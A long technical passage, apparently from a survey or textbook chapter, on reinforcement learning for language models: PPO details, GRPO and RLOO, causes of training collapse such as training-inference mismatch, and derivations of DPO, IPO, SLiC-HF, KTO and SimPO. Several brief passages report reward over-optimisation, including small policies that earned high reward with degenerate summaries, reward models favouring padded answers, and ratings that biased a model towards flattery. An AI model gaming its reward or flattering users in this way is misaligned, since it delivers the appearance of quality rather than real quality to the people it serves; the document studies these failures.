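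The failures were at the smallest size, 1 billion parameters, where two runs ended at KL divergences of about 50 and 85 and GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries less than 20% of the time. One of these policies had learned to leave out the spaces between words. Yet both runs had higher reward than the others, even after the KL penalty, so they looked successful by the training objective. The reward models may explain these failures better than PPO does. At this size they agreed with GPT-3.5 on only about 40% of pairs, worse than chance, compared with 77% at 6.9 billion parameters. But results also varied between seeds with the same settings, so these runs were also unstable in the sense that they weren't repeatable.

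Hugging Face traced one discrepancy to the optimiser. Adam divides each update by a running measure of the gradient's size plus a small constant. PyTorch and TensorFlow add the constant at different points, so with the same constant, PyTorch takes larger steps early in training. On identical data, PyTorch's version led the program to clip 2.0% of ratios, compared with 0.46% for TensorFlow's, and made the policy's KL divergence from its starting point about six times as large. The smallest GPT-2 model performed about the same with either version, but with the largest, PyTorch's caused spikes in KL divergence and score.

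After correcting for this, Hugging Face closely matched OpenAI's learning curves on two style tasks. On summarisation, the team called training "brittle". The reward rose, but the policy overfitted and did not reproduce the copying behaviour that Ziegler and colleagues had reported.

The way the program averages the loss also affects how much each token counts. If it averages within each answer first, a token in a four-token answer has a weight of 1/4 and a token in a seven-token answer has a weight of 1/7. A long bad answer gets a weaker correction per token than a short bad answer, which can encourage rambling. Averaging over all the tokens in the batch removes that difference but gives long answers more influence overall. Lambert notes that developers often pick whichever version gives the steadiest loss.

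### An ablation on programming problems

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, measured how much three such choices matter. They trained a 34-billion-parameter CodeLlama model on APPS, a set of programming problems at three levels of difficulty. A program earned a reward of 10 if it passed all the tests for a problem and 0 otherwise. Because this reward doesn't come from a learned model, a poor result suggests a problem with the optimisation. They also ran the comparison on a dialogue task with a 7-billion-parameter model, which they evaluated with a reward model not used in training.

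| Training | APPS introductory | APPS interview | APPS competition | Dialogue score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 38.6% | 10.1% | 3.9% | 0.532 |
| Baseline PPO, batches of 64 | 18.0% | 2.4% | 1.1% | 0.706 |
| + advantage normalisation | 38.1% | 11.4% | 4.6% | 0.716 |
| + large batches | 42.3% | 14.6% | 7.5% | 0.716 |
| + moving reference model | 44.4% | 18.0% | 9.1% | 0.718 |

The percentages are the share of problems that the model solved in at least one of five attempts, and each row adds a change to the one above it. On introductory problems, baseline PPO cut the starting model's success rate by more than half. Normalising the advantages only reversed this loss, and adding larger batches then raised the rate above its starting point. On dialogue, baseline PPO already achieved 94% of the total gain, so a developer who tested PPO only on dialogue would conclude that these changes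 hardly matter.

The sparse reward probably explains much of the difference. If 2% of the programs for a hard problem pass, a batch of 64 contains about one success and a batch of 512, the team's default, contains about ten. A small batch therefore gives a noisy estimate of what works. A dialogue reward model scores every answer on a continuous scale, so even a small batch provides useful comparisons.

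In the last row, the reference model is a moving average of the policy's weights, so it gradually follows the policy. This is meant to help on tasks where the original model is weak and a penalty tied to it would hold the policy back. However, a moving reference also gives less protection against over-optimisation, because the policy can move any distance from its starting point if it moves slowly. That seems acceptable when software tests supply the reward. It is riskier with a learned reward model, and on dialogue the moving reference added only 0.002.

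Xu and colleagues report each result as a single number with no spread across seeds, so the smaller changes in the table could be noise. The large drop and recovery on APPS are less likely to be noise, since they appear at all three levels of difficulty. They also kept the checkpoint that did best on held-out problems, which is sensible but hides any decline later in the run.

### Removing the critic

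The critic takes up almost half of PPO's memory, and Lambert notes that there is no established best practice for training one on top of a language model. REINFORCE, a much older algorithm, doesn't use a critic. It multiplies the gradient of the answer's log-probability by the reward minus a baseline, which can be as simple as the average reward in the batch. Subtracting a baseline that doesn't depend on the answer makes individual updates less noisy without changing the average update.

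REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) samples several answers to each prompt and uses the average reward of the other answers as each answer's baseline. If the policy writes four summaries of the beach post with rewards of 1.8, 1.5, 0.9 and 0.6, the first summary's baseline is the average of the other three rewards, 1.0, so its advantage is 0.8. The remaining advantages are 0.4, −0.4 and −0.8.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced, subtracts the average of the whole group and divides by its standard deviation:

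$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

The same four summaries get advantages of 1.26, 0.63, −0.63 and −1.26. GRPO keeps PPO's ratio and clipping, but usually adds the KL penalty to the loss instead of subtracting it from the rewards. At 7 billion parameters, GRPO needs 140 GB of memory, including a reward model and a reference model, which is only 14 GB more than DPO.

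Without a critic, every token in an answer gets the same advantage. If a summary wins because it mentions the bicycle, the "Thanks!" at the end gets as much credit as that detail. The program still has to sample and score answers, and GRPO usually needs more samples per prompt than PPO. The extra generation time partly offsets the memory saved by removing the critic.

Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, it gives extra weight to prompts where nearly all the answers are right or nearly all are wrong. For example, if the rewards are 1 and 0, a correct answer gets an advantage of 2.65 when one answer in eight is correct, but only 1 when four in eight are. The variant Dr. GRPO leaves out the division, which makes its advantages the same as RLOO's up to a constant factor. Leaving it out also reduces the weight of a rare success on a hard problem, which may be what the policy most needs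 to learn from. If all the answers to a prompt score the same, the policy learns nothing from that prompt with either version.

According to Lambert, GRPO and its descendants are the common choice as of 2026 for training reasoning models on verifiable rewards, and many developers drop the KL penalty in this training. No survey of what companies run backs up this account. PPO is still in use, and the standard open-source tools still include it.

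Much of the recent work changes only the ratio and the clipping. Group sequence policy optimisation (GSPO) computes one length-adjusted ratio for the whole answer, so that no single token can dominate an update. Clipped importance sampling policy optimisation (CISPO) caps the weight the ratio can give a token but lets every token contribute. Both came from organisations training very large mixture-of-experts models. These models send each token through only part of the network, and their token-level ratios are especially erratic.

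## How online updates become unstable

An online run can fail even when the reward is correct. Most recent work on this problem trains models on mathematics, where a program checks the final answer, so a faulty reward model can't be the cause when the reward suddenly drops. In such a drop, which researchers call a collapse, a policy that has improved for hundreds of updates loses much of what it learned, with no change in the settings or the data.

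### Noisy advantages and a badly fitted critic

Each update changes a token's probability in proportion to its advantage, and the program has to estimate advantages from a small random sample of answers. Lambert notes that the estimates are noisier when rewards are sparse. If the policy solves a problem one time in ten and writes eight answers to it, there is a 43% chance that all eight fail and GRPO learns nothing from it.

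A critic should reduce this noise. The harm a poor critic does depends on λ, which controls how much an advantage relies on the critic's later predictions. At λ = 1, the critic supplies only a baseline. If it predicts 0.2 for a prompt where answers average 1.0, nearly every sampled token looks better than expected, and the update makes good and mediocre answers alike more likely. Over many samples this error cancels, because a baseline does not change the average update.

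At lower values of λ, the critic's error can also bias the average update. For example, if the critic overrates every position after a polite opening, with λ at 0.95 and 53 tokens remaining, about 93% of that error ends up in the opening's advantage. The policy then learns to be polite whether or not politeness increases the reward.

The usual signs of instability are a critic loss that stays high and a reward curve that jumps from batch to batch. The PPO ablation by Xu and colleagues showed that larger batches and normalised advantages help. The type of normalisation seems to matter less in big runs. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) compared three versions on an 8-billion-parameter model with batches of 768 answers. All three performed about equally well, including one that only subtracted the average reward. There is little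 evidence on the critic because most recent experiments use algorithms without one.

### Loss of diversity

Entropy measures how widely a policy spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Two tokens at 50% each give an entropy of 0.69 nats, and a split of 99% to 1% gives 0.06. Reinforcement learning tends to lower entropy, because it can only reinforce tokens that the policy draws, and the policy draws common tokens far more often. If entropy falls close to zero (entropy collapse), all the answers to a prompt are nearly the same and earn the same reward, so the advantages vanish and the reward curve flattens early.

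PPO's clipping contributes to this by slowing the growth of rare tokens' probabilities. With a limit of 20%, a batch stops pushing up a token's probability once it has risen from 1% to 1.2%, or from 50% to 60%. After ten batches of such increases, the token that started at 1% is only at about 6%. DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO, raises only the upper limit, commonly to 28%, which takes the same token to about 12% in ten batches.

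Khatri and colleagues started with this wider limit because it had become the default way to prevent entropy collapse. They later replaced DAPO's loss with CISPO. Both CISPO and GSPO reached a much higher final pass rate than DAPO, but pass rate doesn't measure diversity, so the comparison doesn't show how much variety each method preserves.

### Runaway length

Reasoning models often solve more problems when they write more, so training lengthens their answers. Averaging the loss over the tokens in each answer can lengthen them further, because it reduces the penalty on each token of a long bad answer. The average length rises until many answers reach the length limit. An answer cut off before its conclusion receives no reward, so the average reward can fall even though the model reasons as well as before. Longer answers also make every batch slower to generate.

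Khatri and colleagues allowed 12,288 tokens for reasoning and 2,048 for the solution. When the reasoning ran too long, their program inserted a phrase that ended it and made the model answer. Penalizing long answers is the other common remedy. In their experiments, length penalties mainly changed how quickly a run learned and had little effect on its final performance.

### Stale samples

When generation and training run in parallel, the policy learns from answers that an older version of it wrote. Khatri and colleagues compared two ways of scheduling the work. In one, the policy answers 384 prompts and the trainer then makes eight updates on 48 prompts each, so by the last update the answers are at least seven versions out of date. In the other, called PipelineRL, the generators run continuously and receive new weights after every update, even halfway through an answer, so a single answer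 can contain tokens from several versions of the policy. The trainer pauses whenever it gets a set number of updates ahead of the generators.

Both arrangements reached about the same final pass rate, but PipelineRL used much less compute because less hardware sat idle. A lead of up to eight updates worked best. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) supports the view that some staleness is harmless. It tested several degrees of staleness and found that stable runs from the same base model converged to similar performance.

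Software agents are a harder case because some of their tasks finish in minutes and others take hours or days. *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* (Marek and Ryabinin, 2026) argues that developers should correct for stale samples rather than try to eliminate them, since waiting for the slowest task wastes hardware.

### When generation and training software disagree

An answer can be off-policy even when the latest weights generated it. An inference engine such as vLLM generates the answers, and a separate training engine computes the gradients. Both load the same weights, but they add numbers in different orders and round at different points, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. Marek and Ryabinin give an example in a 4-bit number format. Adding 0.5 and 0.5 and then 2 gives 3. Adding 0.5 to 2 first gives 2, because the format has no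 2.5 and rounds it down, and adding the other 0.5 still gives 2.

Small differences can compound. If the trainer gives every token a probability 1% higher than the inference engine does, then after 1,000 tokens the two probabilities for the whole answer differ by a factor of

$$1.01^{1000} \approx 21{,}000$$

But rounding errors don't all go in the same direction. If each 1% difference is equally likely to go up or down, the typical gap grows only with the square root of the length, reaching a factor of about 1.4 after 1,000 tokens. Real errors lie somewhere between these cases. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured them on a 1.5-billion-parameter model in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* and found that the gap for whole answers widened with length.

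Cancellation doesn't help with a single very large error. *LongCat-Next* (2026), a report on a multimodal model, traces many collapses to one or a few tokens in an answer. Such a token might have a probability above 0.4 in the inference engine and 0.01 in the trainer, while the other tokens' probabilities differ by about 0.001. Entropy exploded in these runs, rising together with gradient size and the gap between the engines, whereas it disappears in the failure described earlier. Strict filtering kept the faulty samples out of training.

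Nor does cancellation remove a small bias that always favours the same tokens. Suppose every answer earns a reward of 1, so there is nothing to learn. The trainer gives a token 50%, but the inference engine gives it 51%. The token turns up slightly too often, and each appearance raises its probability, so the trainer moves towards 51%. The inference engine then receives the new weights, adds the same bias and samples the token 52% of the time. Marek and Ryabinin separate this effect from real learning:

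$$\mathbb{E}_q[R\,s] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_q[R]\;\mathbb{E}_q[s]}_{\text{drift}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Cov}_q(R,\,s)}_{\text{signal}}$$

Here q is the inference engine's distribution over the next token, R is the reward, and s is the gradient of the trainer's log-probability for the sampled token. If the trainer and the inference engine give the same distribution, the average of s is zero and the drift disappears. Otherwise, the drift pulls the trainer towards the inference engine with a strength that depends on the average reward.

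This also explains why online training can be less stable than offline training. Marek and Ryabinin trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on arithmetic puzzles and deliberately altered the weights of the copy that generated the answers. With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, offline training was stable and online training was at its least stable. An offline learner eventually matches the fixed source it imitates, while an online learner imitates a copy of itself that changes with every update. Subtracting the group's average reward made the online run steadier but didn't remove the drift, because the expected advantage still isn't zero partway through an answer.

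### Removing the mismatch

The clearest test of whether the mismatch causes instability comes from an experiment that removed it and changed nothing else. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) introduces VeXact, an inference engine that reproduces the trainer's probabilities exactly. The team trained a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on mathematics with REINFORCE, once with vLLM and once with VeXact. With vLLM, the training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255 after step 280, and the validation reward fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With VeXact, both rewards kept rising, reaching 0.753 in training and 0.534 in validation.

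Clipping did not prevent instability. In GRPO runs with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the training reward stayed at about 0.93 with VeXact. With vLLM, when the trainer recalculated the old policy's probabilities, the reward fell from 0.87 to about 0.40 within 650 steps, recovered somewhat, and ended near zero after step 1,665. When the trainer used vLLM's own probabilities instead, the reward declined to about 0.4. Training with VeXact was also stable with two other random seeds and with a small Llama model.

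A developer watching the usual curves could have missed the start of the first failure. The estimated KL divergence between the new and old policies stayed nearly flat for about 700 steps, although the reward was already falling. One common estimate averages signed per-token differences, so positive and negative differences cancelled, but the errors did not cancel in the updates because they affected tokens with positive and negative advantages differently.

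In the other failing set-up, the trainer improved its own version of the policy without improving the one that wrote the answers. During the first ten steps on a set of school maths problems, the log-probabilities of 17.3% of tokens moved in the opposite direction to their advantages, compared with none when using VeXact.

### Higher precision

Qi and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the number format. BF16, the usual 16-bit format, covers very large and very small numbers but keeps few digits. Between 1 and 2, the values it can represent are 1/128 apart, compared with 1/1,024 for the older FP16. Switching to FP16 made the mismatch over whole answers about 24 times smaller.

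They then collected 1,460 maths problems that their 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 20 to 80% of the time, so a sound algorithm should eventually solve nearly all of them. With BF16, GRPO peaked at 73% in one software framework and 84% in another, then collapsed. With FP16, a simple policy gradient reached 99%, and the differences between algorithms almost vanished. Using 32-bit numbers in the inference engine also stabilised BF16 training, but made generation take nearly three times as long. The mismatch grew before runs collapsed, so its growth may serve as an early warning.

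Khatri and colleagues used 32-bit numbers only in the final layer, which turns the network's output into token probabilities. This raised their estimate of the final pass rate from 0.52 to 0.61. The fix may not be enough elsewhere, since Qi and colleagues cite earlier runs that collapsed despite it.

### Importance weights

A developer can also keep the mismatch and correct for it with importance weights, which multiply each token's update by the trainer's probability divided by the inference engine's. The LongCat-Next token, with 0.01 in the trainer and 0.4 in the inference engine, would get a weight of 1/40. The correction is right on average, but a token with 0.2 in the trainer and 0.01 in the inference engine gets a weight of 20 and can dominate the batch. Developers therefore cap large weights or drop the tokens that have them.

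With BF16, capping the weights token by token delayed the collapse in Qi and colleagues' test but did not prevent it. Runs peaked at 82% and 88% in the two frameworks. Using a single weight for the whole answer, and dropping answers with the most extreme weights, kept training stable and reached 95%. The model learned slowly, however, because multiplying the ratios of hundreds of tokens gives very noisy weights. It scored 34% on the 2024 AIME competition problems, compared with 39% after FP16 training. These corrections to GRPO also need an extra pass through the model, which increases training compute by about a quarter.

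Capping token weights and also rejecting answers with too much accumulated mismatch worked better in the VeXact experiments. Training with both methods closely tracked the zero-mismatch run. That run made the thresholds much easier to choose, but most developers don't have one to use as a guide.

### Mixture-of-experts models

In a mixture-of-experts model, a tiny rounding difference can make the router pick different parts of the network (experts) for the same token in the two engines, and the calculations then diverge from that layer on. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, found that these routing disagreements greatly increase the number of extreme errors. They compared corrections on three such models, with three seeds each. The table gives average accuracy on five maths benchmarks:

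| Correction | Qwen1.5-MoE | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 28.9% | 35.2% | 67.8% |
| None | 31.0% | 35.8% | 68.3% |
| FP16 | 31.0% | 36.1% | 68.5% |
| Exact importance weights | 32.5% | 35.5% | 68.7% |
| Weights with a fixed cap | 31.4% | 36.0% | 69.1% |
| Dropping tokens outside a range (IcePop) | 34.2% | 36.7% | 69.0% |
| Cap that depends on confidence (CIS) | 34.8% | 37.2% | 69.9% |

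FP16 performed barely better than no correction. Qi and colleagues had reported clear gains with FP16 on a mixture-of-experts model, but all those runs also used importance weights, which may explain the difference. Higher precision reduces rounding error but does not force the engines to choose the same experts. The uncorrected runs here did not collapse on average, but they gained less than they could have.

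CIS, the team's own method, caps the ratio at 1 + λ(1 − p), where p is the trainer's probability for the token and λ is a threshold set to 2.3 (unrelated to the λ used for advantages). The cap is about 3.1 for a token at 10% and 1.02 for one at 99%. A looser cap for unlikely tokens makes sense because the same disagreement between engines changes their ratio a lot, but hardly changes the ratio for likely tokens. CIS had the best average on every model, though on several individual benchmarks its lead over IcePop was smaller than the variation between seeds. A badly chosen correction did far more damage than no correction. When the team lowered the fixed cap from 2 to 1.13, average accuracy on Qwen1.5-MoE fell to 8.9%, well below the untrained starting point.

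*Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025) proposes routing replay, which records the experts the inference engine used and sends the tokens to the same ones during training. The recorded routes become outdated as the policy changes, so *PR2* (2026) tries to predict how the router will change over the next few updates.

### Slower updates and score centring

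*Beyond Precision* (2026) shows that the mismatch changes during training, so a developer can influence it by changing the size of the updates. Halving the learning rate at set intervals kept the mismatch at a safe level.

Marek and Ryabinin instead remove the drift term from their equation. Their method, score centring, subtracts the average of s from each token's gradient, and computes that average from the inference engine's probabilities for the 128 most likely tokens. They tested it with an inference engine that stored a 30-billion-parameter model's weights at reduced precision. It matched or beat importance weighting, and its lead grew as precision fell. When precision was only slightly reduced, though, uncorrected training remained stable for 800 steps and did just as well. They had trouble finding natural set-ups with enough mismatch to separate the best methods in short runs. Collapse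 is therefore a risk in long or poorly matched runs, but not the normal result of online runs.

### Predicting long runs

If training is stable, early results can indicate how a longer run will turn out. Khatri and colleagues fitted the pass rate R on held-out problems to a curve in computing time C:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

R_0 is the starting pass rate and A the ceiling. C_mid is the computing time at which the run has made half its total gain, and B controls how steeply the curve climbs. With B at 1, doubling the time from C_mid takes the run from half to two-thirds of the gain. The team fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of an 8-billion-parameter run, and it closely predicted the next 50,000. But they applied the curve only to recipes that had already passed a stability screen, and some of their early designs broke down beyond about 4,000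 GPU-hours.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) qualifies this result by reporting that forecasts for up to twice the computing time used in the fit were reliable in mathematics but varied more in coding and planning. The plateau also appears so late that most runs never reach it, and a straight line against the logarithm of computing time fitted the data about as well as a curve with a plateau. A short run may therefore provide little evidence of how high the plateau is.

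### What carries over to preference rewards

The mismatch arises before any reward enters the calculation, so it must also affect RLHF with a learned reward model. Drift could be worse with a reward model because its scores have no fixed zero. By Marek and Ryabinin's equation, adding 100 to every score would greatly increase the drift unless the program subtracts a baseline. Stale samples and PPO's limit on rare tokens have the same effects whether or not the reward is learned.

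The experiments with FP16, CIS, score centring and VeXact used checkable answers, so the sizes of their effects may not carry over to RLHF. The summaries in the classic RLHF experiments had at most 53 tokens, over which a consistent 1% error per token compounds to a factor of only 1.7. Those runs also had a KL penalty, which many reasoning runs leave out. The short outputs and the penalty should both make a collapse less likely, but the experiments with checkable answers did not test this.

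Khatri and colleagues' curve is poorly suited to preference training, because a learned reward can keep rising while the true quality of the answers falls. Forcibly stopping long answers limits their length, but the reward model can still give higher scores to padded answers within that limit. A more stable optimiser can also make over-optimisation worse, because a run that would have crashed early can continue for thousands more updates and further exploit the reward model's errors.

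### Is RLHF inherently unstable?

The claim that online RLHF is unstable had some basis in 2023. Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023), who worked with learned rewards in *Delve into PPO*, wrote that stable RLHF training was still "a puzzle" and identified constraints on the policy's movement as the key to making PPO work. Three years later, much of the instability looks like an engineering problem. The best evidence is the VeXact runs, where training with the same algorithm, model and data either collapsed or kept improving depending on the software that generated the answers.

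Online training is inherently more sensitive to small errors than supervised fine-tuning. The policy learns from its own output, so a small persistent error can feed back and grow, whereas supervised fine-tuning tolerates answers from an entirely different model. Developers therefore need exact software, higher precision or a well-chosen correction. With such measures, online training has run stably for thousands of updates on mathematics. The same is plausible for learned preference rewards because the mechanism is shared, but no comparable experiments support it yet.

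## Training directly on preference pairs and ranked lists

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on stored pairs of answers, which avoids the feedback loop of online training. Its classification loss comes from the same objective that RLHF maximises.

### Deriving the DPO loss

The derivation starts from the exact solution of the RLHF objective. The best policy, π*, multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by exp(r/β), and dividing by Z(x) makes the results sum to one. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

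$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

This expression also shows why π* is the best policy. Put it into the RLHF objective for one prompt, and the reference model drops out:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\!\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*\big)$$

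The first term on the right doesn't depend on the policy. The KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two policies are identical, so the maximum is at π = π*.

RLHF starts with a reward and searches for the policy that is optimal for it. DPO uses the relation in the other direction and treats the policy as the definition of a reward. The Bradley-Terry formula needs only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. Both rewards contain the same term β log Z(x), so it cancels:

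$$r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

The cancellation makes the method practical, because Z(x) covers too many answers to compute. What remains is to replace the unknown π* with the policy in training and put the difference into the reward model's loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\!\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

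The quantity β log(π/π_ref) is the answer's implicit reward. *Direct Preference Optimization* proves that restricting rewards to this form does not limit which choices they can predict or which optimal policies they can have. Two rewards that differ only by a function of the prompt predict the same choices and have the same optimal policy. Each family of such rewards contains exactly one of the implicit form, the one for which Z(x) equals 1.

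### What the derivation assumes

The proof requires a positive β and a reference model that gives every answer a nonzero probability. It also assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. If labellers prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce their choices, and training with the DPO loss will fit a compromise between them.

The algebra assumes the policy can assign any probability to any answer. A real network uses the same parameters for all its answers, so raising one answer's probability also changes the probabilities of others.

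The remaining assumption concerns the data. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* describes the KL constraint as implicit in the loss through the reference model, which is accurate at the exact optimum with unlimited data. RLHF computes the KL penalty on answers generated by the current policy, but the DPO loss is computed only on the stored answers. A DPO policy can therefore move probability from one answer outside the dataset to another, however strange, without changing the loss.

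### One pair worked through

Suppose β is 0.1 and training has changed the log-probabilities of a pair as follows:

| | Preferred answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model's log-probability | −20 | −18 |
| Policy's log-probability | −21 | −25 |
| Log-ratio | −1 | −7 |
| Implicit reward | −0.1 | −0.7 |

At the start of training, the policy is a copy of the reference model, so both implicit rewards are zero and the loss is log 2, or 0.693. Once the margin between the rewards reaches 0.6, the implied chance that a labeller picks the preferred answer is 65%, and the loss has fallen to about 0.437.

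The policy ranks the two answers better than the reference model did. The reference model was about seven times as likely to write the rejected answer as the preferred one, while the policy is about 55 times as likely to write the preferred one. But the preferred answer has become less probable, by a factor of 2.7. The margin grew because the rejected answer's probability fell much further, by a factor of about 1,100. Log-probabilities of −19 and −23 would give the same loss, but the preferred answer would have become more probable. The probability lost by both answers has moved to other answers that don't appear in the loss. This is called likelihood displacement, and it is a common failure in offline training.

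The gradient shows how hard the loss acts on each pair:

$$\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_l) - \hat r(x,y_w)\big)\,\big(\nabla \log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi(y_l \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Here r̂ is the implicit reward. Each update is meant to make the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. Its weight is the probability that the implicit rewards give to the wrong choice, which was 0.5 at the start and is now 0.35. The weight shrinks as the margin grows but never reaches zero. According to *Direct Preference Optimization*, a version without the weight could make the model degenerate.

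### IPO and SLiC-HF: limiting the margin

The DPO loss keeps falling as the margin between the preferred and rejected responses widens, so repeated training on the same pairs can push the two responses' probabilities apart indefinitely. Identity preference optimisation (IPO) instead sets a target for the gap.

Its derivation starts from a more general objective, which *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) sets out:

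$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\big[\Psi\big(P(y \succ y')\big)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

P is the probability that people prefer the policy's answer y to an answer y' from some fixed comparison model, and Ψ determines the value assigned to that probability. RLHF and DPO correspond to the log odds, Ψ(q) = log(q/(1−q)), which is 2.2 at a win rate of 90%, 4.6 at 99% and infinite at 100%, more than any KL penalty can offset. Observed win rates of 100% are common in preference data, because when a pair has only one label, the preferred answer has won every recorded comparison. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) reports the IPO team's conclusion that DPO then fits the dataset at the expense of the KL penalty.

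IPO sets Ψ(q) = q, so a certain win is worth only 1. The resulting loss is a squared error:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \left(\log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2$$

The parameter τ has the same role as β. At τ = 0.1, the target gap is 5. The log-ratios in the worked pair differ by 6, so IPO would narrow the gap while DPO would keep widening it. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) notes that IPO doesn't need the Bradley-Terry model, and mentions a synthetic experiment in which DPO was prone to overfitting and IPO avoided it.

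A fixed target also has drawbacks. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that the target is a fixed distance from the reference model's log-probability gap between the two answers, which may be badly wrong. If the reference model puts the rejected answer ahead by 8 in log-probability, a policy that hits the target of 5 still has it ahead by 3, making it about 20 times as probable as the preferred answer. IPO also controls only the gap between the two log-probabilities. In the worked example, log-probabilities of −21 and −24 would bring its loss to zero, although the preferred answer has become less probable.

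Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, limit the margin with a hinge loss, which falls in a straight line until the margin reaches a set size and is then flat:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SLiC}} = \max\big(0,\; \delta - \log \pi(y_w \mid x) + \log \pi(y_l \mid x)\big) - \lambda \log \pi(y_{\text{target}} \mid x)$$

They set δ to 1. In the worked pair, the policy's log-probabilities differ by 4, which is more than δ, so the first term is zero and no longer affects training. The second term trains the policy to imitate a good answer, such as a human-written summary. This keeps the policy near the supervised model without holding a second copy of the weights in memory.

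The team tested the method on the Reddit summaries with a 770-million-parameter T5 model. In the simplest version, they trained it directly on people's comparisons of summaries that other models had written. An 11-billion-parameter ranking model then ranked its summaries above human-written ones 82.9% of the time. The rate was 45.0% before this training and 51.7% when the model only imitated the preferred summaries, so much of the improvement came from using the rejected summaries too.

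The loss fell as expected, but the summaries kept getting longer and their length never settled. The team had to use the ranking model to pick a good checkpoint, and that checkpoint's summaries averaged 41 words, up from 24 before training. They suspected the cause was training on other models' text. In another version, their own model wrote eight summaries of each post and the ranking model turned them into pairs. These runs converged reliably and reached a win rate of 86.2%, with summaries of about 38 words. The steadier length is more persuasive than the higher win rate, which is weak evidence because the same ranking model labelled the pairs and judged the results.

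### KTO: learning from single labels

A developer may have answers that users marked as good or bad but no second answer to compare them with. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, introduced in *KTO* (2024), learns from such labels. Its name refers to the psychologists behind prospect theory, which holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. For an answer with log-ratio ℓ = log(π/π_ref), the loss is

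$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}} = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\big(1 - \sigma(\beta(\ell - z))\big) & \text{if the answer is good} \\ \lambda_U\big(1 - \sigma(\beta(z - \ell))\big) & \text{if it is bad} \end{cases}$$

The reference point z is an estimate of the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model. *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* (2024), which adapts KTO to image generators, averages it over all prompts in the dataset. A good answer therefore has to gain more probability than the policy's answers typically gain.

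In the worked pair, the preferred answer has a log-ratio of −1. If z is 2, β is 0.1 and both weights are 1, that answer's KTO loss has risen from 0.50 at the start to 0.57, while the rejected answer's loss has fallen to 0.29. The DPO loss for the pair fell because the gap between the answers had widened. KTO computes a separate loss for each answer, so the preferred answer's loss rises when that answer becomes less likely.

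The weights λ_D and λ_U let a developer compensate when one kind of label is scarce, and *MR-Align* (2025) describes KTO as robust to such imbalance. In the *KTO* paper's experiments, the method matched or outperformed methods trained on pairs. The thumbs ratings behind the GPT-4o update are the type of label KTO uses, and a different loss would not have removed their bias towards flattery.

### SimPO and ORPO: no reference model

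*SimPO* (2024) drops the reference model and uses the policy's average log-probability per token as the implicit reward. *MDPO* (2025), which applies the method to mathematics, gives the loss as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log \pi(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right)\right]$$

where |y| is the number of tokens and γ is a margin that the preferred answer should exceed. Suppose the preferred answer in the worked pair has 14 tokens and the rejected one has 10. Their averages are −1.5 and −2.5. With β at 2 and γ at 1, the loss is 0.31.

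Dividing by length matters because every extra token lowers an answer's total log-probability. In the example, the reference model gives the rejected answer the higher total (−18 against −20) but the preferred answer the higher average (−1.43 against −1.80). *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) gives the main argument for this reward, which is that the policy also favours higher-scoring answers when it generates text. This is often not true of DPO, because its reward measures change from the reference model, so an improbable answer can score highly.

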